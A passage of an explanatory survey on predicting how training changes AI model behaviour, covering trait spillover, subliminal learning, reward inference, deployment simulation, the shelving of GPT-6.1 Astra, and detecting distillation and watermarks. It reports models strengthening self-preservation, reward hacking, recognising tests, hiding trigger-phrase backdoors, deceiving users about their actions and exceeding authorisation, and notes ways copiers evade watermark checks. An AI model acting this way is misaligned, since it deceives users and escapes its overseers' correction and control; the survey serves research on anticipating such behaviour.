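Training can also change traits that have no obvious connection with the one the developer wants. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied this spillover among 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, risk-taking and claiming to be sentient. They increased each trait in up to four ways:

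- instructing the model to show it
- putting eight examples in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning, with a judge's score for the trait as the reward

All 24 traits were measured after each intervention. The average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the intended one. Some unwelcome side effects appeared in all three models tested. Supervised training for cooperation made models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience strengthened self-preservation.

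The researchers then compared ways of forecasting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with observed spillover |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
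| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts | About 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| Models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of the second trait on the first | 0.18 |

The best method trained a different model on the same examples, so part of its success may come from the examples rather than from any similarity between the models. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that no set of answers demonstrates only one trait. An answer written to show cooperation also has a tone and a level of confidence, which any model may also learn.

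The third row is informative because its forecast ignores which trait the developer is training. Fine-tuning seems to push a model in a characteristic direction, called drift. Qwen3.5-9B tended to drift back towards its base model, and the size of the drift in each trait had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the two models in that trait. A forecaster who knows how the base model behaves can therefore anticipate some effects of almost any further training.

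Claude Opus 5.5 could read the trait definitions and the test questions but had no results from earlier runs. Giving it a theory to reason from, such as the idea that traits go together in models as they do in humans, did not clearly improve its forecasts.

Supervised and reinforcement learning produced different patterns of side effects, even with the same model and the same intended trait. The best predictor of spillover from reinforcement learning was again the spillover from the same method on other models, with a correlation of 0.63. The reverse effect was nearly useless as a predictor for supervised training, but had a correlation of 0.56 for reinforcement learning. So a forecaster needs to know both the trait and the training method. The persona selection model does not explain this difference, although Hunter and colleagues think it gets the general direction right.

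These figures come from one run for each combination of trait, method and model. Some of the unexplained variation may be due to differences between random seeds, which no forecast based on the training recipe could capture.

### Representations of values

A written definition of a trait may be a poor guide to how a model treats it internally. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. They trained four base models separately on each of 49 of these values, using both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two given answers. They then measured how well each resulting model followed all 66 values in situations where two of them conflicted.

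They scored each change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. If a model followed a value 60% of the time and training on another value raised this to 80%, the score was 0.5, because the rate had risen halfway to 100%. If the rate fell from 60% to 30%, the score was −0.5.

To predict the scores, the researchers gave each value a representation, a list of numbers that stands for it. The simplest kind came from a language program that converts the value's written description into numbers. Another kind came from the activity inside the base model:

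1. The researchers collected answers that supported the value and answers that opposed it.
2. They recorded the model's average internal activity for each group.
3. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with the value.

Two values with similar directions should strongly affect each other in training. The best methods based on internal activity had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the observed scores, compared with only 0.05 for the descriptions. Even an ideal measure of similarity would have reached only about 0.89, because similarity is symmetric, whereas training on one value can affect another more than the reverse.

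The answers in step 1 were generic examples, separate from the training data. The forecast therefore needed access to the base model's internal activity but no earlier fine-tuning on any of the values. A correlation of 0.45 leaves many individual effects unpredicted.

The same representations also helped predict the effects of training on several values together. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted text that went against those values into the model's replies and checked whether the model returned to the values. Models trained on sets with more similar representations resisted the inserted text better, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions had no significant relationship with resistance.

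### Data that look harmless

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it (Cloud et al., 2025). For example, a teacher model with a preference for pandas generates sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers develops the same preference. A developer who read the training data would see only numbers and get no warning. The forecaster from AlignmentForecastBench would probably fail here too, because it relies on a language model to detect what is wrong.

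In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast such effects without reading the data for meaning. They prepared four datasets, each favouring one target (pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom), and had people and language models remove any example that seemed related to it. A keyword search and a language model that read the data both predicted a rate of zero for every target, partly because similar checks had already removed anything these two methods could recognise.

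Their own method looks at how the data affect the activity inside the model before any fine-tuning. They ran the model on the training examples, recorded its activity at the last token of each one, and averaged the results. They then asked test questions, such as what the model's favourite animal was, and added this average to its activity while it answered:

ã = a + k · h

Here a is the model's normal activity in a layer, h is the average from the training data, k sets the strength of the effect, and ã is the activity that results. The forecast was how often the model then named the target. The whole procedure took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

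These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were close. The third got the direction right but badly underestimated the change, as did a forecast of the panda data's effect on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The researchers forecast that this model's rate would be 23.2%, but after fine-tuning it was 63.4%.

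The forecast for New York City was in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also reduced how often the model named the city, to only 0.8%. The drop seems to be an effect of fine-tuning in general, like the drift that Hunter and colleagues measured, and a method that uses only the content of the data would miss it.

Even the good forecasts may overstate how accurate the method would be in practice, because Wang and colleagues tried strengths between 0 and 8 and reported the best result as their forecast. A developer who had not yet trained the model could not know which strength would give the best result. A fair test would choose the strength using some datasets and then apply it to others.

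Still, the method found some signal where reading found none. Blank and colleagues (2026), whom Liu and colleagues cite, suggest that data from a teacher model can carry a particular direction of internal activity, even if the text has no visible connection with the trait. This may explain the result. If so, a developer could look for that direction, but only with access to the model's internals. Companies that offer fine-tuning of proprietary models such as GPT-4.1 do not usually give their customers that access.

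### The information behind the forecasts

The more accurate forecasts mostly relied on the results of earlier training. The combined forecaster learned its base rates and weights from 2,336 known outcomes and used the data mainly to tell hazardous datasets from safe ones. The straight-line method used the trained model's in-domain rate and a line fitted to earlier models. The best spillover forecasts used how the same examples had affected other models. Value representations and the method for subliminal learning measured activity in the model before fine-tuning, so in principle they needed no earlier fine-tuning results, but they were less accurate or less thoroughly tested.

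Chen and colleagues gave three leading language models a table of results from fine-tuning weaker models on the same dataset. The AUROC of their forecasts rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the improvement came from the first result in the table. A developer could therefore learn a good deal by fine-tuning one small, cheap model before the expensive one.

A trial on a small model can also miss a problem. Fine-tuning on insecure code mostly misaligns very large models, so a developer who had tried it on a small one would probably have seen nothing wrong. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice affects small models too, so the same trial would have revealed the problem.

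## Predicting an agent in a new setting from its observed behaviour

A developer can expect a trained model to keep behaving as it has before in familiar settings. To predict what it will do in an unfamiliar one, it may help to treat the model as an agent, something that chooses actions because it expects them to serve its goals. Suppose a woman takes the train north every Friday. Her past journeys don't show what she will do during a rail strike, but someone who knows that she is visiting her mother and owns a car can guess that she will drive. Inferring an agent's goals and beliefs from its behaviour is harder than making a prediction once they are known.

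### Inferring a reward from actions

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, which is a score for each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour. Researchers have mostly wanted to use it to learn what people value, so that machines can pursue the same things, but the reasoning applies to any agent.

More than one reward function always fits an agent's observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe two ambiguities identified by earlier researchers. The first is that doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged, which is harmless because the order of preference is also unchanged. The second is that two substantially different reward functions may favour the same actions in one environment. An observer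 can tell them apart by watching the agent in enough other environments, provided the agent always acts optimally.

People do not always act optimally, so many methods model them as noisily rational, with the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Someone choosing between actions worth 1 and 0 picks the better one about 73% of the time. This model accounts for random mistakes but not systematic ones. Suppose a man wants to exercise but stays on the sofa nine evenings in ten. Fitting the model to his behaviour would give the sofa a higher value than exercise, by ln 9, or about 2.2.

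Armstrong and Mindermann therefore separate an agent's reward, R, from its planner, p, the process that turns a reward into behaviour. The behaviour itself is a policy, π, which gives the agent's action in every situation:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R. Suppose Ann always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Ann is | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Her planner picks |
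|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | The drink with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | The drink with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Tea, whatever the rewards |

Watching Ann in more situations would not resolve the ambiguity, because the same construction works for a complete list of what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer has this list and can already predict all her actions. The ambiguity matters to someone using the inferred reward for another purpose, such as ordering a drink for her. It would also matter if her planner changed. If the anti-rational Ann learned to plan properly, she would switch to coffee, while the rational Ann would stay with tea.

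### Why simplicity does not settle it

The anti-rational explanation looks contrived, so one might hope to rule it out by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate the whole policy, with one short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
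2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are close to the minimum.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs. Every sensible explanation therefore has an opposite that is almost as simple.

Simplicity may even count against the realistic explanation, because human planning has many specific biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A realistic model of human planning would have to include the size of each effect. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. The rest depends on the programming language used to write the explanations, because someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single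 symbol. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

The observer has to add assumptions about what the agent is likely to want or how well it plans, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. If the observer assumes that Ann usually picks the drink she prefers, only the first row of the table remains possible. The observer could not confirm that assumption by watching her, however long they watched. People routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and their judgments often agree, so they presumably share such assumptions.

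Looking inside the agent may also help. In another of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that his hand is weak. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, from his confident manner, that his hand is strong. The two rewards are exact opposites, but she calls in both cases. An observer who could see the procedure she follows might learn whether she relies on the cards or on Bob's manner, but would still have to know what each step meant. Researchers who inspect a neural network have the same difficulty.

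### What a competent agent's behaviour leaves open

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) starts from much more favourable assumptions. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and that it chooses the action it believes is best. The agent also correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it, an assumption called grounding. Grounding may be a reasonable assumption for a system that learned by reinforcement in that environment.

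The observer still does not know the agent's world model, which is its beliefs about what causes what. Bellot and colleagues represent this as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each express one variable as a function of its causes and some unobserved factors. Changing the environment replaces one or more of these equations, and the agent's choice then depends on what the rest of its model implies.

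Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximise the chance of recovery. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and is naturally at level 1 in two of the types and level 0 in the other three. The AI has learned how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment.

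A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. Three of the five types never had this level before, so the earlier data cannot show how they would respond. Two world models fit all the earlier data but fill this gap differently:

| Types that recover at level 1 | Model 1, treatment A | Model 1, treatment B | Model 2, treatment A | Model 2, treatment B |
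|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally at level 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Moved there by the drug | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All patients | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model 1 would choose B and one with model 2 would choose A, though both would have behaved identically until then. Training only on red circles and blue squares creates the same ambiguity, because an AI that learned to tell them apart by colour would behave the same in training as one that learned to do so by shape.

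### A bound on the agent's preference

The earlier data still limit what the AI could prefer. Let Δ be the recovery rate the AI expects from B in the new setting minus the rate it expects from A, so that it chooses B if Δ is positive. If the AI has no other information about the patient, the lowest value of Δ that fits the data is

Δ_min = P_B(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P_A(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1

Z is the blood pressure level, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. P_B(Z = 1, Y = 1) is the share of all patients on B in the earlier data who had level 1 and recovered. P_A(Z = 1, Y = 0) is the share of all patients on A who had level 1 and did not recover.

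Both types with level 1, who make up 0.4 of all patients, recovered on B. One of them, making up 0.2 of all patients, failed to recover on A. The lowest possible Δ is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Swapping the treatments gives 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8 as the lowest value for A's advantage over B, so Δ lies between −0.4 and 0.8. This range is narrower than the −1 to 1 possible with no data, but it still includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

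The formula describes the worst case for B, in which every patient whose response at level 1 is unknown would recover on A but not on B. Model 2 is this case, and its Δ is 40% − 80%, or −0.4. Bellot and colleagues call such a bound tight because at least one world model that fits the data reaches it. No other analysis of the same data could improve the bound.

The more often the new condition occurred in the earlier data, the narrower the range of possible Δ. In an invented variation, 90% of patients naturally have level 1. On B, 80% of all patients have level 1 and recover, and on A, 60% have level 1 and do not recover. The lowest possible Δ is then 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, so the AI must choose B, whatever it believes about the remaining patients. Observing an agent in several environments can narrow the range in a similar way.

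Weaker assumptions widen it. Bellot and colleagues work through several versions of the original example:

| What the observer can assume | Lowest advantage of B over A | Lowest advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | About −0.55 | About −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
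| 90% of new patients have level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure will change in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the AI's earlier behaviour gives no information about its choice. The same is true if the observer has no idea how the AI's proxy relates to recovery, a situation close to the ambiguity about rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The figures in the fourth row are not necessarily tight, so the AI might be more predictable than they suggest.

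Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be determined from its behaviour, even when its environment stays the same. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that its decision would have turned out equally well for a person from a different group, such as another gender or race. Whatever behaviour is observed, the AI might perceive no difference in outcome between the groups, and the range of possible values for that difference always has a width of 1. Observers can therefore never establish from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair, by this standard. The AI's belief about how much harm its decisions cause is somewhat easier to bound.

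All these limits are worst cases, because they treat every world model that fits the data as possible without accounting for which are more likely. A forecaster who knows which solutions training favours, such as those that use colour rather than shape, could do better than the bounds suggest. But the bounds also assume unlimited data, no feedback loops between variables, and an agent whose behaviour follows from one consistent world model, which may not be true of the models trained on insecure code.

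### Learning to forecast from a single run

Another approach is to predict behaviour directly, without identifying goals or beliefs. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026, *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*) did this for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Because the working often leaves out things that influenced the answer, reading it as an explanation can be misleading. The researchers instead trained a second model, a behaviour forecaster, to find patterns in the working that help predict behaviour.

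The forecaster is a copy of the target model, trained further to output numbers instead of text. From one run on a question, it predicts either how likely the target is to give the same answer again or how much removing each part of the question would change that answer. To get the correct values for training, the researchers ran the target ten times on each question and, for the second task, ten times on each shortened version.

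With Qwen3.5-2B as the target, the forecaster made better predictions than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, much larger models that simply read the same working. Its predictions of repeated answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the measured rates, compared with 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.22 for GPT-5.4. For the effects of removing parts of the question, the scores were 0.65 for the forecaster, 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.42 for GPT-5.4. The forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power.

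It did less well on new kinds of question. With another target, OLMo-3-7B-Think, Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two datasets and tested them on a third. They then gave the forecasters a short period of training on the third dataset, at most about 600 steps, and tested them again:

| New dataset | Repeated answers, before | Repeated answers, after | Removed parts, before | Removed parts, after |
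|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Before the extra training, the forecaster could not usefully predict repeated answers to logic puzzles. It could predict the effects of removing parts of a question, but less accurately than after the training. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how well the method works on substantially different tasks.

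The paper's claim that the working carries information is better supported for repeated answers than for removed parts. Without the working, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32 for repeated answers, but only from 0.72 to 0.71 for removed parts. The paper nevertheless describes the loss as substantial on both tasks.

### Simulating a deployment

A developer who has the finished model can also test it on the kind of input it will meet after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT:

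1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use another model to count the replies that show each known kind.
5. After release, make the same counts on real conversations and compare.

Models sometimes recognise ordinary safety tests as tests and behave differently. The method helps with this problem. When it used real conversations, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in ordinary use.

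The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They looked back at the earlier releases as a further check.

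When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, covers only forbidden content. On the cases that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, probably partly because some misbehaviours are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but not on average. The results therefore did not support the researchers' advance hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate. The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. It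 was the more accurate forecast for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developer intended. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment, which removed any difference between old and new users. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved unrealistically. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

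*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar check for customer-service agents. The check ran batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and caught failures before any customer saw them. The developers replaced every tool that could change a customer's records with an imitation that returned plausible answers, so the check did not test the agents' real side effects.

In terms of Bellot and colleagues' bounds, a simulation makes the new setting more like one the developer has already observed. This works well for users' messages, because next month's conversations mostly resemble last month's. It helps less with agents that act through tools, since each action can change the situation they face next. A simulation also requires a trained model, so it can help a developer decide whether to release the model but not whether to train it.

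### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced such a decision in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately described to users what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further by reinforcement learning.

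OpenAI found these problems by testing the trained model, but they may still have been foreseeable. Stronger evidence that they were unforeseeable would be a serious forecast, made from the training plan, that turned out to be wrong. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy" when tasks became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A developer who trains a model to keep going might well expect it to overstep more often. The predecessor's behaviour could also have been a warning, since the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

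## Working out from a model's outputs how it was trained

When GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved, OpenAI could consult its training records. Outsiders often have only the model's outputs, and even a very long record of outputs leaves some questions about the training unanswered.

### Moore's limit

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved a limit on what a record of a machine's inputs and outputs can establish. He considered machines with a finite number of internal states. Each state has a fixed output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. An experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but cannot open the machine. Moore showed that, for any experiment, some different machine would have given the same results. A further experiment could tell the two apart, but other machines would still fit all the results. This is true even if the experimenter can test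 several copies of the machine.

Suppose a box has one button and one lamp, and the lamp stays off through 100 presses. The lamp may never light, or the box may count the presses and light the lamp on the 101st. To count that far, the box needs more than 100 states, because it must be in a different state after each press. If the experimenter knows that the box has at most ten states, ten presses with the lamp off are enough to show that it will never light, because by then the box has passed through every state it can reach. Moore proved that an experiment can identify a machine when the experimenter knows a limit on its size, provided that the machine has no redundant states and can get from any state to any other.

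A neural network on a computer is finite too, but a billion weights of 16 bits each allow 2^16,000,000,000 settings, so the limit is too large to help. Some of the models trained on insecure code behaved like the counting machine, because they gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. A tester who did not know the phrase could have asked thousands of questions without seeing a misaligned answer.

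Even a complete description of a network might not show how it was trained, since two training recipes can produce the same network. But an investigator choosing only between a few candidate recipes does not need to identify the network exactly, because one distinctive marker can be enough.

### Whether one model learned from another

The easiest case is distillation, because a student picks up its teacher's way of writing along with its skills. It also matters commercially, since a competitor can put questions to a company's model and train its own model cheaply on the answers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a way to identify the teacher from a list of candidates. It relies on a reference, which is usually an earlier version of the suspected student:

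1. Choose a set of questions. They can differ from the ones in the student's training data.
2. Collect each candidate teacher's answers.
3. Calculate the suspect's average loss per token on each answer.
4. Calculate the reference's loss on the same answers.
5. Subtract the suspect's loss from the reference's, and average the result for each teacher.

If ℓ_S is the suspect's loss and ℓ_R the reference's, the score for an answer is

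score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

A high score means that the answer has become much more probable since the earlier version. Here is an invented example with two candidates:

| Candidate teacher | Reference's loss | Suspect's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.40 |

B is the better guess for the teacher, even though the suspect has a lower loss on A's answers. The reference, an earlier version of the suspect, already predicted A's answers well, perhaps because A writes simple, repetitive text. The suspect has improved far more on B's answers. Subtracting the reference's loss from the suspect's removes most of what the two versions have in common and leaves what changed between them.

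To test the method, Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 small students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved at mathematics. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Using the suspect's loss without a reference identified the right teacher for only 2, which is worse than guessing. In a separate test, training on 32 of the teacher's answers was enough to make a student traceable.

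Rawat and colleagues also tested the method on seven public models that other developers had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the source from ten candidates every time, though the researchers did not know the exact prompts used to distil most of the models.

Accuracy on those seven models fell to zero when the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning. Many companies hide their models' full reasoning, so an outside auditor may be unable to test whether one of those models was the teacher. A company investigating the theft of its own model would have access to that reasoning.

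The method also needs a suitable reference model. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had taught a small Llama model, the method worked with reference models fine-tuned to follow instructions but failed with the corresponding base models. It also made mistakes when the teacher had been given unusual instructions. When the teacher had been told to answer in a special format, the method was right for only two of four students. It was right for three when the researchers first showed the candidate teachers some of the student's answers, so that the candidates would imitate the student's style.

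### When the teacher may not be on the list

One candidate teacher always has the highest average score, even if the suspect model learned from none of them. So Rawat and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest average scores and reported distillation only if that gap exceeded a threshold. They tested this on 76 cases and removed the true teacher from the list in half of them, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

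The threshold was correct in 82.9% of cases for new students of the teachers used to set it, but in only 60.5% for students of other teachers. The gap's size depends heavily on the teacher. Students of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning, had such small gaps that a stricter statistical test detected only one of seven. The same test detected all 12 students of the other two teachers.

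This weakness matters for models whose history is disputed. Rawat and colleagues applied the method to QwQ-32B, an open model released in March 2025, using its November 2024 preview as the reference. DeepSeek-R1, which was released between the two, ranked first among the candidate teachers by a wide margin. This is consistent with QwQ-32B having been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but they call the results preliminary because real models may have several teachers and the candidates may have learned from one another.

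They also found a marker specific to OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which use characters outside the basic keyboard set unusually often. They replaced these characters in o1's answers with plain codes and measured how much the loss rose, relative to the reference. The increase was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students of o1, and at most 0.037 for nine models with no known link to o1 or o3. With so few models and only 100 questions, this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

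An earlier method for image models did not need a reference. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, used the student's weights to generate artificial inputs, then chose the teacher whose outputs on those inputs were most similar to the student's. This was considerably more accurate than the alternatives they tried, but it requires the student's weights, which the owner of a commercial model normally keeps secret.

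### Watermarks planted in advance

A company can make its model easier to trace by adding a marker, such as a text watermark, before anyone copies it. The watermark uses a secret key to influence which of several plausible tokens the model picks. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can test for it. Student models trained on watermarked answers can acquire a faint version of the same pattern.

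Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, describe a way to find this trace from the suspect's text alone. The teacher's owner does the following:

1. Generate answers from the teacher with the real key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys that the company has never used.
2. Collect the suspect's answers to a separate set of questions.
3. Feed all the answers to a small, unrelated model and calculate, for each collection, the change in that model's weights that would make those answers more probable.
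4. Remove the directions of change that answers from ordinary, unwatermarked models have in common.
5. Compare the direction that remains for the suspect with the one for each key.

If the suspect learned from the watermarked text, its direction should be closer to the real key's than to the decoys'. The comparison gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000

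If no decoy matches equally well, p is 0.001. A model that never learned from the watermarked text would reach that value by chance about once in a thousand tests, so the investigator knows the false-alarm rate without assuming anything about how the model works.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on students with 24 different architectures, distilled from a watermarked teacher on mathematics problems. They used three versions of the watermark, which differ in how many preceding tokens help determine the next choice, and trained up to 1,200 students for each. The table gives the share of students detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

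| Preceding tokens | Chang and colleagues' method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

The earlier method counts how often the suspect model outputs tokens that the key favours, so it needs the same short sequences to recur. Longer sequences recur less often, which helps explain the method's decline. Most of the students that the new method missed had failed to learn the mathematics. For one of these, Gemma-2-2B, the earlier method detected 88% of copies with the one-token watermark, compared with 7% for the new method.

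A copier can still avoid detection. With the three-token watermark, detection was no better than chance when at most 10% of the training answers carried the watermark. Reinforcement learning after distillation left the trace intact, but supervised fine-tuning on unwatermarked reasoning almost erased it from the suspect model's text. The trace remained in the weights, where an investigator with access could find it.

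Detection also depends on the choice of questions. In one test with the one-token watermark, the method detected 96% of students when it used the kind of mathematics problems they had learned from, and none when it used programming questions or general conversation. An investigator who finds no watermark with questions from one subject therefore cannot rule out that the model was trained on watermarked outputs.

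Watermarking the answers does not help if a thief steals the model, because the thief can generate text without the watermarking key. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) instead puts the watermark in the weights of a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The method trains a few secretly chosen experts to favour a secret list of tokens. To test a text, the owner runs it through a copy of the watermarked model to see where those experts would have been active, then checks whether the tokens that follow come from the list unusually often.

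Across eight models, this method detected 92.5% of watermarked text on average, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. After distillation into a model of a different design, it still detected about 80%. Fine-tuning the stolen model for 1,000 steps reduced detection to between 60% and 66%.

The false-alarm rate can matter more than the detection rate. Suppose one suspect in a hundred copied the watermarked model. A test that detects 79% of copies with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a likelihood ratio of 790, so a positive result raises the probability of copying from 1% to about 89%. A test that detects 92.5% of copies with a false-alarm rate of 1% has a likelihood ratio of 92.5, so a positive result raises the probability to only about 48%.

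### Which learning rule a network used

Finding the teacher reveals something about the training data. It is harder to identify the network's learning rule, the procedure that turns its errors into changes to its weights. Neuroscientists would like to identify the brain's learning rule, which nobody knows. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues tried this on artificial networks whose rules they had chosen themselves.

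In one study, researchers trained 1,056 networks on tasks involving images or sounds, using ten architectures and four learning rules. Two of the rules, gradient descent with momentum and Adam, calculate the gradient in the standard way and differ mainly in the size of the steps they take. The other two, feedback alignment and information alignment, are closer to what a brain might do, because they send the error back through a separate set of connections rather than the exact reverse of the forward ones.

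During training, Nayebi and colleagues recorded summary statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights or activity. They trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these records. The best classifier hardly ever confused one rule with another, whereas guessing would have been right 25% of the time. When the classifiers made mistakes, they mostly confused momentum with Adam.

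The method also worked on architectures that were not in the classifier's training data. It worked less well on new tasks, particularly when the classifier was trained on networks that had learned with labels and then tested on networks that had learned without them. An investigator therefore needs example networks trained under roughly similar conditions.

Task performance would have been a poor guide to the learning rule. Networks trained with momentum and with information alignment reached similar accuracy on a large image-recognition task, but the classifiers used the internal records to separate them easily.

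### The course of learning and its result

The classifiers were given records of each network throughout its training. When Nayebi and colleagues replaced each record with its average over time, accuracy mostly fell, although the best classifier lost little accuracy if it had statistics of the weights. They also cite an earlier study of adult macaques, in which time-averaged recordings from the visual cortex could not be used to distinguish many kinds of learning rule. An adult brain has already done most of its learning, so such recordings mainly show the result.

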